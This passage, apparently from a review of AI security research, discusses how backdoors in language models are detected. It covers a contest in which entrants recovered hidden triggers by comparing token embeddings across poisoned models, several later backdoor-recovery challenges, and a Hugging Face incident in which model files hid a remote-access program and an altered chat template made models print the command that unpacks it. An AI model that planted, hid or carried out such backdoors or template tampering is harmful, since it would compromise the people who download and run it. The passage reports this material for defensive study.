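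Selectivity didn't stop the two best entrants, who used more than the models' behaviour. They compared the vectors that the five models assign to each token and looked for tokens whose vectors differed most. This let the winning team narrow about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. In the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out to the runner-up, who guessed the missing pieces.

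This worked under favourable conditions. A quarter of the training data was poisoned, and the organisers had hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Entrants also had five models with the same origin but different backdoors. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have such a set.

### Newer contests and real cases

More recent contests use larger or less familiar models, but they don't settle how selectivity affects detection. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is one entrant's account of a challenge from the trading firm Jane Street to find backdoors in three chat models, which turned out to be versions of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Prompting the models and studying their activations didn't work, but the entrant found the backdoors in some of them with other white-box methods. Model size alone evidently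 doesn't make a backdoor impossible to find, though these are partial results from one person.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers a prize for finding one exact trigger sentence. Its organisers say that every published scanner they could run on the model missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. The organisers built the backdoor and ran these tests themselves. They also say that the backdoor lacks the statistical signature that training normally leaves, so the result may not apply to ordinary poisoned models. The IEEE SaTML's *Anti-BAD Challenge*, which held its test phase in February 2026, used undisclosed poisoning methods but asked entrants to remove backdoors rather than detect them.

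There are hardly any confirmed real attacks that could show whether these artificial backdoors are realistic. The documented poisoning incidents that NIST lists involved no hidden triggers. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reported a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-access program in the model files and later altered the chat template, the text that formats each prompt, so that the model would print the command to unpack the program.

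Those attackers tampered with the files around the weights and didn't need to train a backdoor. A scan for such tampering can't show how many of the other models have backdoors in their weights. Researchers therefore can't yet say how selective real attackers make their triggers, or how often existing detectors would miss those backdoors.
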